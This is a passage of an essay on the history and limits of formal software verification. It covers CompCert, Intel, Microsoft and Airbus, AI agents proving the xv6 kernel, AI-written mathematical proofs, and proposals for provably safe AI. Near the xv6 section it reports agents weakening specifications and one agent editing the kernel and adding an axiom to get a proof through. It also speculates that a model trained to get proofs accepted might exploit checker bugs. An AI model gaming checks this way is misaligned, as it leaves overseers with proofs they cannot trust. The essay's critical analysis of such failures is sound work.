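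Outside such industries, there is less reason to choose CompCert. In Leroy's 2009 tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran more than twice as fast as those compiled with GCC without optimisation, but 7% slower than those compiled at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower than at its second. The tests used few programs and a version of GCC that is now very old. CompCert still lacked loop optimisations and instruction scheduling in 2018, so the gap may well have grown.

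The proof has also grown, to 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. Proving future compilers correct may take much less work. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes what is apparently the first tool that can, without human guidance, prove the correctness of a compiler for a language new to the tool.

For ATR, the main benefit is less testing. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), which carries AbsInt's announcement, proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests that engineers would otherwise run on the compiled program. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that people with a proof would drop other safeguards, and here the rules allow engineers to drop some tests. Dropping them seems reasonable for errors in the passes that the proof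 covers. It is riskier for errors in the final stage, which prints and fills in instructions and has had most of CompCert's known bugs, unless engineers check that stage in some other way.

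## How most software became reliable without full proof

Hardly any of the software people use has a proof like CompCert's or seL4's, and most of it works anyway. Hoare set out to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). Twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, professionally written software had one to ten errors per thousand lines when it reached customers, and any of them could in principle have a spectacular effect on the whole system.

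The prediction was wrong. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that engineers updated thousands of times a year. Hoare also cited MacKenzie, the historian of the VIPER project, who found that software errors accounted for only about ten of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Most of those ten deaths came from a couple of cases in which cancer patients received the wrong dose of radiation.

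Software errors cause financial losses as well as deaths. In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare cited a US Department of Commerce report that put the cost of programming errors to the world economy at tens of billions of dollars a year. Users bore most of this cost through small, frequent losses. Software had become reliable enough for people to depend on, even though it still contained many errors.

### Why ordinary methods worked

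Hoare's explanation has four parts: management, testing, debugging and over-engineering.

Well-managed projects reviewed every stage of the work. Designers had to explain to a group of colleagues why they were confident in a design, and had to rework it if the group was not satisfied. De Millo and colleagues thought a similar social process made theorems trustworthy.

Testing was harder to explain, because Dijkstra had pointed out that it can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Hoare answered by comparing programming to manufacturing. When a product fails a test, a good manufacturer looks for the fault in the production line as well as in the product. A severe test of a program likewise tests the people and methods that produced it. If a team's programs pass such tests the first time, its methods are probably good, and the code that the tests didn't cover is probably good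 too.

Most programmers, however, just fix the bug and carry on. Hoare compared this to controlling mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite, a method that fails with mosquitoes but seems to work with bugs. He suggested that it works because people use programs in very stereotyped ways. Normal testing and operation run less than 20% of the code in a large system. Bugs in code that runs often show up quickly and programmers remove them, while the rest rarely cause trouble.

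There may be a great many of these errors. Suppose that each remaining error would turn up only once in 5,000 years, and that users still discover 100 new ones a year. Then the program must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. If programmers fixed every error that users found, and introduced no new ones, they would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. Hoare offered this as a conjecture, and seL4 fits it, since programs were already running on the kernel when the proof exposed another 144 bugs.

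Over-engineering limits the damage from errors. Programmers add redundant checks for conditions that should be impossible, and they write separate programs that look for suspicious records and reset them to safe values. Such programs have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The resets occasionally lose data. Nobody notices this in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not have recommended the technique for air traffic control.

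Research on proof also helped indirectly. It gave programmers good reasons to avoid jumps to arbitrary lines and to declare what type of data each variable holds. A compiler that checks types proves a small fact about every program it accepts.

### Attackers look for the rare bugs

By 2009 Hoare thought he had been "spectacularly wrong" about testing, and that his basic mistake had been to treat proof and testing as competing methods when they support each other. At Microsoft, where he worked after retiring from university, he was surprised to find programmers putting assertions in their code that they did not intend to prove. The assertions ran during overnight tests and showed where an error had occurred.

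He and others had also expected some fatal accident to persuade managers to take up verification, but none did. After a software fault destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, managers responded by testing more, on the reasonable grounds that a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. Industry became interested in verification because of hackers, whose attacks occasionally shut down commercial activity worldwide at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time.

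Debugging works because ordinary users rarely meet the errors it leaves behind. But an attacker who finds an error that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years can trigger it every day. Hoare thought that no reasonable testing strategy could remove such vulnerabilities and that only automatic analysis of the program's text could find them. Language models also have both ordinary users and attackers. Millions of uneventful conversations are good evidence about ordinary use, but weak evidence about what someone searching for a jailbreak will find.

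### Intel after the division bug

The chip industry took up proof earlier than most of the software industry, and for a different reason. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions because entries were missing from the lookup table it used to divide. *Intel's $475 million error*, a forum post quoting an analysis of the chip's circuits, reports 16 missing entries, five of which cause wrong answers. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace the faulty chips. It wrote off $475 million, according to *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2005), a talk by an Intel verification researcher.

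Testing could not rule out another such error. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and simulating a chip before it exists is slow. A simulation of Intel's later Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. Intel ran simulations on a large group of servers before making the chip, and in total they covered a few minutes of the chip's running time.

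*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel made proof the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations. That part handles more than 2,700 basic operations. For each one, the engineers proved that the circuit writes back the result the specification gives for the same input. They did this mostly by symbolic simulation, in which letters stand for unknown 0s and 1s. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, the output is "a and b", so one run covers all four combinations of inputs.

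The work took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as testing would have required. Three bugs in this part of the design survived into the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other part. Testing of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Two of these five bugs were in places where the engineers had not finished the proof, and the other three got through because the formal specification was wrong. In one of those three, the circuit and the specification both reused material from an earlier project, and the same intended change was left out of both. De Millo and colleagues had warned about this lack of independence.

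The property was narrow, but it covered the kind of error that had cost Intel $475 million, and proving it took about as much effort as the tests it replaced. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that thorough verification of this part had by then been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

### Microsoft's driver rules

Microsoft applied proof to drivers, the programs that let an operating system control devices such as printers and network cards. It did so because driver bugs caused 85% of the crashes in Windows XP, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). Other companies wrote many of these drivers, which had to follow complicated rules for using Windows. For example, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock.

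Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier tested drivers against such rules automatically. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains how its original engine, SLAM, worked, with an example much like this one:

```
if x > 0 then acquire the lock
use the device
if x > 0 then release the lock
```

SLAM starts with a simplified version of the driver that records only whether the driver holds the lock. This version ignores x, so each "if" can go either way. SLAM therefore finds an apparent error, in which the driver skips the first line and then releases a lock it never acquired. It checks this path against the real code and finds that the path is impossible, because x would have to be greater than 0 on the third line but not on the first. SLAM then makes the simplified version also record whether x > 0, searches again, and finds no error. The simplified version allows everything that the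 real driver can do, so the real driver obeys the rule too.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran the verifier after all its other checking tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. The method was practical because each rule, once written, applied to thousands of drivers. Early on, a senior manager complained that writing a rule took a PhD. Later, software engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules that came with the Windows 7 version.

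A printer driver could obey all the rules and still be incorrect, for example by turning every page black. The tool also worked poorly on programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, and from Windows 8.1 it used a different engine that explored programs only up to a chosen bound.

Microsoft has since abandoned the Static Driver Verifier. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says that the tool is missing from the driver kit for Windows 24H2 and that the company will concentrate on CodeQL. CodeQL works on a wider range of driver projects, and a separate team already maintains it. It lets developers search code for particular patterns, which is good for finding known kinds of mistake but does not prove that none are left. Few of the developers who replied were sorry to lose the verifier. They said it had become hard to run and was finding fewer and fewer problems, and one blamed years of neglect.

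### Airbus and run-time errors

The analyser Astrée, which MTU used to support CompCert's proof, was built for aircraft software. It proves that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array. The C language and a few programming guidelines already define these errors, so nobody has to write a specification for each program. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page by the group at ENS in Paris that developed the tool, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. It analysed all 132,000 lines in 80 minutes without human help.

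Astrée does this by working out the range of values each variable could take. If i can be anything from 0 to 10 and an array has only four places, Astrée warns that writing to place i may be an error. The ranges are sometimes too wide, which causes false alarms. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, an analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that x − x lies between −10 and 10, although it is always 0. The analyser then warns that 1 / (x − x + 1) might divide by zero.

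In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how they dealt with such alarms at Airbus. The first analysis of a program of about 200,000 lines produced 467 alarms. Many came from a single routine used repeatedly in the program. Each time the analysis passed through it, the range of possible values grew, once by a factor of 200, until it included numbers too large for the computer to store. Delmas and Souyris could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added a new setting, which reduced the number of alarms to 327. The engineers then had to work through the rest, because the proof is incomplete while any alarm remains unexplained.

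Airbus wanted to save on testing, which was becoming too expensive as its programs grew. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that, for one critical application on the A380, Airbus replaced the usual tests of individual units of code with proofs. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues), which has authors from Airbus and Dassault, found that replacing tests with proof was worthwhile at both companies because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated work.

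### Checking a design before writing the code

Engineers can also check a design before anyone turns it into a program, when mistakes are much easier to fix. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have done this since 2011, using model checking and a specification language called TLA+. The company has also verified some small components, including parts of its encryption library.

A correct design can still lead to faulty code. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* looks at programs based on Raft, a formally specified method for keeping several servers in agreement. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It accepts that programmers would produce vastly more bugs if they started without a formal specification, but says the finished code is only as good as the programmers' assumptions.

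### Three systems with verified code

Researchers have tried to close this gap by proving the code itself correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of the resulting systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. The protocols are hard to implement because any server may crash and the network may lose, repeat or reorder messages.

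Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, checking whether these three systems had bugs known from other systems, and building a tool that caused the faults networks and disks are allowed to cause.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both |
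| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed servers to carry out the same request twice |
| Tools used with the verifier | 3 | A tool reported success when the program that searches for proofs had crashed |
| The protocols | 0 | – |

The example from the specifications concerns IronFleet. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the message twice, the counter should still go up by only 1. IronFleet filtered out repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug because they had never understood the property they were proving to include such a filter, though a customer who read the word "verified" might well have assumed that the proof covered it.

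One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code involved code that a tool had generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the requests it had missed ran out of memory and crashed. The proof didn't rule out this crash because it assumed unlimited memory.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found none in the verified systems. They found reports of 12 such bugs from a single year in four unverified systems in real use, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that it does not answer the useful question of which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does support the more limited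 conclusion that the proofs prevented a difficult class of error and that the remaining errors were concentrated in a small area. The interfaces where the bugs occurred were usually only a few hundred lines long, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Four obstacles

The companies that adopted proof mostly proved narrow properties, and four obstacles explain why they rarely went further.

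Proving seL4 correct took five times as much work as writing it. Delmas and Souyris thought that proving properties of complete programs with theorem provers was still beyond the reach of software engineers. At Intel, most of the proofs about calculations were routine, but the control circuits needed an invariant with about 800 parts, and Kaivola and colleagues called finding invariants "something of a black art". Automatic tools have limits too. After four years, a successor to Astrée could analyse all 1.6 million lines of an aircraft program in which several tasks run at once, but it still gave many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR. AI systems are now reducing the work that proof takes.

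**The effort of specification.** Much of the work at Intel went into stating what each of the 2,700 operations should do, even though the public description of the processor's instructions already filled two volumes. Hoare expected that there would always be a point at which writing a specification is not worth the effort and testing is good enough.

Fonseca and colleagues collected reports of 555 bugs in the four unverified systems. Only 12 were in the protocols, which have short, well-studied specifications. Another 390 were in management tools and in the code that stores data on each server. Proofs of the protocols alone would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the worst ones. To prevent most of the others with proofs, someone would first have to write down exactly what many ordinary features should do.

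Frequent changes are a serious obstacle to formal verification mainly when people have to repair the proof by hand, as the seL4 team did. Kaivola and colleagues report that people in industry often complain that formal verification "is usually late", but change is less of a problem when a computer can redo the proof. Intel ran a selection of its proofs every night and all of them every week, and these runs caught most of the design errors. At Airbus and Dassault, proof was worthwhile because maintenance was easier.

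There was little demand for proof because testing usually found the bugs first. Kaivola and colleagues explain that when engineers add proof to thorough testing, the tests find most of the bugs and are credited with finding them. A small amount of proof then finds nothing new, and a large amount finds a few obscure bugs at great expense. Intel got good value from proof only when it stopped doing most of the tests.

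The companies that write software also bear little of the cost of its errors. Hoare thought that a company taken to court could always defend itself by showing that it had followed normal practice. He had noted in 1996 that error rates in other industries fell dramatically once those who made the errors, rather than their customers, had to bear the cost. Intel had to replace its faulty chips, and Airbus has to satisfy regulators before an aircraft can fly, but most software companies can release a fix after their customers have found the bug.

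If proofs took almost no time or money to produce, a company could prove its program again after every change, and two of the four obstacles would largely disappear. Somebody would still have to write the specification, and the company would still need a reason to want a proof.

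## When AI systems write the proofs

By 2026, AI agents could do most of the proving, which made it easier to see how much of the difficulty of verifying software had come from writing proofs. The experience of Intel, Microsoft and Airbus suggests that verified software was scarce for other reasons too, although *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the scarcity to "one stubborn reason: the proofs must be written by hand".

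### Why nobody has to trust the model

An AI system writes proofs in a loop. It proposes a proof and a proof assistant checks it. If a step fails, the system reads the error message and tries again. Suppose it has to verify the program that finds the largest of K numbers, and it proposes this invariant:

max is at least as large as each of the first i numbers, and 1 ≤ i ≤ K.

The statement is true before the first pass and after every pass, but it is too weak to imply that max equals some number in the list, so the checker rejects the proof of that part of the postcondition. The system adds "and max equals one of them", and the checker accepts the proof.

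It doesn't matter whether an AI system guessed a proof or failed a thousand times before finding it, because the proof assistant's small kernel checks the proof. That check makes the proof easier to trust. CompCert treats its unproved register allocator the same way, by checking its output. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

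But the checker now has to withstand more than it used to. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a bug in Coq was unlikely to matter because a team would have to trigger it by accident. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might well find such a bug and use it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, acknowledges that Lean has already had one bug that undermined its soundness. The post still considers a Lean proof important evidence, provided that people first run some tests on AI-written code.

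### From benchmark problems to a kernel

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On pure verification in Dafny, success rates had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from September 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They also cover only tasks in which the model received a finished specification.

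Large systems were harder to verify. *PROMISE* (April 2026) reported that AI tools often proved fewer than 30% of the intermediate results in benchmarks drawn from seL4 and from FSCQ, a verified file system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested its system by giving it the opening lines of proofs that experts had finished and having it complete them. By this measure, the system saved 71.1% of the experts' effort on average. This figure probably overstates the savings, because an expert starting from nothing doesn't know which opening lines will lead to a proof.

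General programming agents then overtook the purpose-built tools, according to *Harnessing Code Agents*. In probably the largest test so far, Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system written for teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers several other commands, and it still holds if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

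| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Work on proofs and proof tools | 20 person-years | 102 days, for two people directing AI agents |
| Proof written | 200,000 lines | About 1.27 million lines |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| File system and disk driver in the proof | No, they run outside the kernel | Yes |
| Proved never to get stuck | Yes | No |
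| Proved not to leak information between programs | Yes, except through timing | No |

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, 102 days comes to about seven person-months. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented servers or the researchers' time. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the theorems differ and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on proof tools that the seL4 team didn't have. But xv6 was harder in one important way, because it wasn't designed for verification and the researchers changed little apart from fixing bugs.

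They found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and two in the description of the processor or its translation into Lean. One kernel bug could make a newly loaded program run leftover instructions from an earlier one, because xv6 never made the processor discard its old copies. Another involved requests to kill process number 0, which doesn't exist. The kernel marked an empty slot as killed, and whichever process later got that slot died at once. This broke none of the kernel's invariants. The researchers noticed it while specifying the kill request, because an accurate specification looked so strange.

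Changes also took little work. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts from a person. Most updates only shifted addresses in the compiled kernel, so they are not comparable to adding reply capabilities to seL4. The longest update, which also involved a change to the specification, took about 12 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that revising existing specifications was the slowest part of the project.

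### What the two researchers had to understand

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. Most were short requests to prove a particular function. The long ones usually told the agents which abstractions to use, because the agents were bad at inventing them.

In the file system, for example, the agents described every operation by its effect on the contents of disk blocks. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They finished them only after the researchers made them define files and directories and reason about those instead.

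Several times an agent spent days producing new lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame themselves, because each time they had not fully understood the problem they had set. They threw the work away, stated the goal more precisely and started again, up to three times for the hardest parts. The agents did the detailed reasoning, but somebody still had to understand how the kernel was organised and why it worked.

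### Proofs that hardly anyone has read

In mathematics, AI systems have produced proofs that people could rely on before they could read them. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ possible settings of n switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially with n, and many results about the difficulty of other problems came to depend on their conjecture.

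OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, with a proof checked in Lean. Impagliazzo, who helped review it, found the first version completely unreadable, according to a news report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). The reviewers prepared a clearer version for publication, but a fully readable proof is still to come. The Lean check nevertheless gives people a good reason to believe the proof, provided that the formal statement matches the intended claim. De Millo and colleagues had argued that people would have no good reason to believe a proof like this.

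Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that statement correct, although it gives a weaker bound than the paper does. Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm, in the version with the paper's best bound, cannot do better than trying every setting until a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), far too many for any computer to store. The theorem matters a great deal to theorists, but the algorithm doesn't help with any actual puzzle. Szeider had to study the algorithm to learn this, because the Lean check shows only that the theorem is true.

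Other AI-written proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and checking it required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores, according to the Xena post. OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down took 17 hours to formalise and check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Human referees had spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not fully certify it.

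Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve important open problems, but argued that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the declaration. They feared that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could damage the conditions in which mathematical ideas develop. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians can interpret AI proofs as a community.

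Both sides' arguments hold even if the proofs are correct. The medallists want explanations, as Lipton did, but a certificate is enough for a company that needs a kernel that won't crash.

A certificate has to certify the right claim. When OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a committee of five experts reviewed it before its release. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction,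 which no proof checker could have detected.

Sometimes the gap between the announced theorem and the proved one is much wider. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its papers in October, and Xena reports that the code for about 38 of them does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

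### A specification that any program meets

A weak specification can be hard to spot. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that looks for a number x in a list sorted from smallest to largest, with no repeats. The program should return the position of x, or 0 if x is not there. The system writes this specification:

Precondition: K is at least 1, and a[i] < a[j] for every i and j from 1 to K.

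Postcondition: either a[result] = x, or the result is 0 and x is not in the list.

The postcondition is fine. The precondition looks like a definition of "sorted", but it should apply only when i is less than j. As written, it also applies when i and j are both 1, where it requires a[1] < a[1]. No number is less than itself, so no list meets the precondition.

A statement {P} program {Q} applies only to runs that start with P true. Here there are no such runs, so every program meets the specification, including one that always returns 1. The checker will accept a proof of that program, and the proof will contain no mistake.

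Two quick tests would expose the problem. A reviewer can ask for a proof that an ordinary sorted list, such as 3, 5, 8, meets the precondition. A reviewer can also submit an obviously wrong program and see whether it passes, much as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. AI systems can run many such tests with little effort. But somebody has to decide what counts as obviously wrong, and the tests won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

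### Reviewing what the agents wrote

The xv6 project had a similar problem. Its agents had proved a theorem that the file system survives crashes, but the theorem assumed that the machine started with a new disk image after every reboot, so it didn't cover the disk that a crash leaves behind. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it to the end and found out only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

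Agents also changed function specifications to make the proofs easier. One agent, stuck on a proof, changed the kernel and added an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof, to get around a bug it had not recognised. De Millo and colleagues had worried about programmers adjusting specifications to suit their programs, and agents can do this far faster than anyone can read the changes.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied mainly on the theorem about the whole system for protection. Proving it requires the specifications of individual functions to fit together, so if an agent weakens one too far, the final proof fails. Rocq can also list every axiom that the proof uses. People can therefore concentrate on the theorem's statement and leave most of the agents' work unread.

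That statement still relies on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus more than 21,000 lines of the standard description of the processor. The 4,627 lines are less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote, but they are about 70% as long as the kernel itself. This gives some support to Turner's 1979 complaint that writing a specification is just more programming. But about 3,000 of those lines describe the memory and devices, and people verifying other software for the same machine could reuse them.

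The researchers tested their description of the machine against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They ran 77 tests and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the disk carried out requests in order according to their description, but the emulator sometimes changed the order. The proof could not have revealed this, because it assumed the description was correct. Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended this kind of testing for CompCert.

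A theorem statement is easier to review when it uses only definitions that people have already checked. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers. Its target statements use only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts review. Anyone who trusts Mathlib can judge these statements without reading the definitions that the AI created during the project.

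This isn't always possible. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial AI-written code, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The post considers the proof's success the best evidence that the statement is right. A successful proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, since a false theorem has no proof, but it is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove, like the one in the precondition for the sorted list.

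Some tools try to work without human-written specifications. *FM-Agent* (2026) calls the need for ready-made specifications a major barrier in large systems. Its tool uses a language model to reason about programs in Hoare's style and has found many bugs, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound. Developers who mainly want fewer bugs may prefer bug-finding to proof, as Microsoft eventually did for its drivers.

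People who do want proofs have more to review as later work builds on more AI-written material. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large formal libraries to prove a famous result in algebra. Expert review of what the definitions mean takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to skip it and carry on as long as the checker accepts the proofs. Guu calls the result "semantic debt", meaning that the library still compiles but its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

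## Proposals to build AI systems with proved safety

If AI systems can easily write long proofs, people might use those proofs to keep AI safe. Two groups of researchers proposed this before AI could do most of the proving. Under the first proposal, developers would turn what a neural network has learned into an ordinary program and prove things about the program. Under the second, they would leave the network as it is and check each of its answers before anyone acts on it.

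For example, a laboratory might ask an AI system to design the DNA for an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic, and to send the design to a machine that makes DNA to order. The same system and machine could produce part of a deadly virus, by mistake or because somebody asked for it.

### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that neural networks are very good at learning but that nobody needs them for running what they have learned. Training improves the weights a little at a time, which is far easier than searching through all possible programs. Once a network has found a good method, an ordinary program that uses the same method should work just as well. For the laboratory's request, their plan would go like this:

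1. Developers train a network to design enzymes.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, such as that the system never produces a design that would harm humans.
3. A second AI system studies the network's weights, works out its method and writes it down as code. Alternatively, a language model writes the code directly.
4. An AI system proves that the code meets the specification. The proof travels with the code, an idea called proof-carrying code that George Necula proposed in the 1990s.
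5. Processors check the proof before they run the code, and the synthesis machine demands a proof of safety before it makes any DNA.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks them. The finished system excludes the neural network because they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification.

Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality, and their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. So if no proof of a system's safety exists, its safety can be violated in some situation that fits the assumptions, and a powerful AI might find a way to do it. But the assumptions may be loose enough to allow violations that could never happen in reality.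 A proof can also exist before anyone finds it, so the seL4 kernel did not become any safer on the day its team finished the proof. The argument works better as a point about evidence, because a capable AI system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but it could not produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

### Extracting code from 62 small networks

The third step is the one that needs interpretability, and Tegmark and colleagues at MIT have tried it on a small scale. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. They then used a tool called MIPS to try to convert each network into Python code automatically.

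One task was adding two binary numbers. The network reads one digit of each number at a time and keeps a list of internal values as it goes. The researchers plotted 10,000 of these lists as points, which fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters are enough to store two bits, in this case the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS gives each cluster a pair of bits, makes a table of how the inputs move the network between clusters, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. For addition, the right formula is to carry a 1 if at least two of the three digits (one from each number and the old carry) are 1, which is the rule people learn at school.

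MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and 19 were solved by neither.

The researchers had made the job easier by looking for the smallest network that could do each task and dropping any task that the networks failed to learn with 100% accuracy. All 62 remaining networks therefore worked perfectly in tests, but MIPS still failed to turn 30 of them into programs. Success also required only that the program be perfectly accurate, without a proof. Michaud and colleagues called the work a "modest first step".

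The alternative in step 3, in which a language model writes the code directly, has since made much more progress. AI agents can now write programs with proofs and have verified a small operating system. But programmers already knew how to write that kind of software. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that translates languages as well as a network does, and extraction was meant to produce one from the network. Much of what a network has learned may be millions of loosely related facts and habits, so the extracted program could be nearly as hard to understand as the weights.

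### Checking the answer instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plan that does not require anyone to understand the network. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. The plan requires a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.

The AI system first proposes a DNA sequence to meet the laboratory's request. The world model describes how molecular structures are related to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. The verifier then looks for a proof that, if the world model is right, the risk of harm is below a limit people set in advance. The machine makes the DNA if the verifier finds a proof, and otherwise makes nothing.

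Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
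| Verifier | No measured guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Nobody expects to reach the right-hand column in every row. A more realistic system might combine a world model that experts have fully checked with a proof that only a machine can check.

The group also explains why a world model might be easier to build than a readable version of the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and checking that a move is legal requires only the rules. Whether biology is like chess in this respect is an empirical question.

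### The missing rules

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. He objects that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools to handle. This is true, but neither proposal requires verifying the weights. His other main objection is more serious. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches the world.

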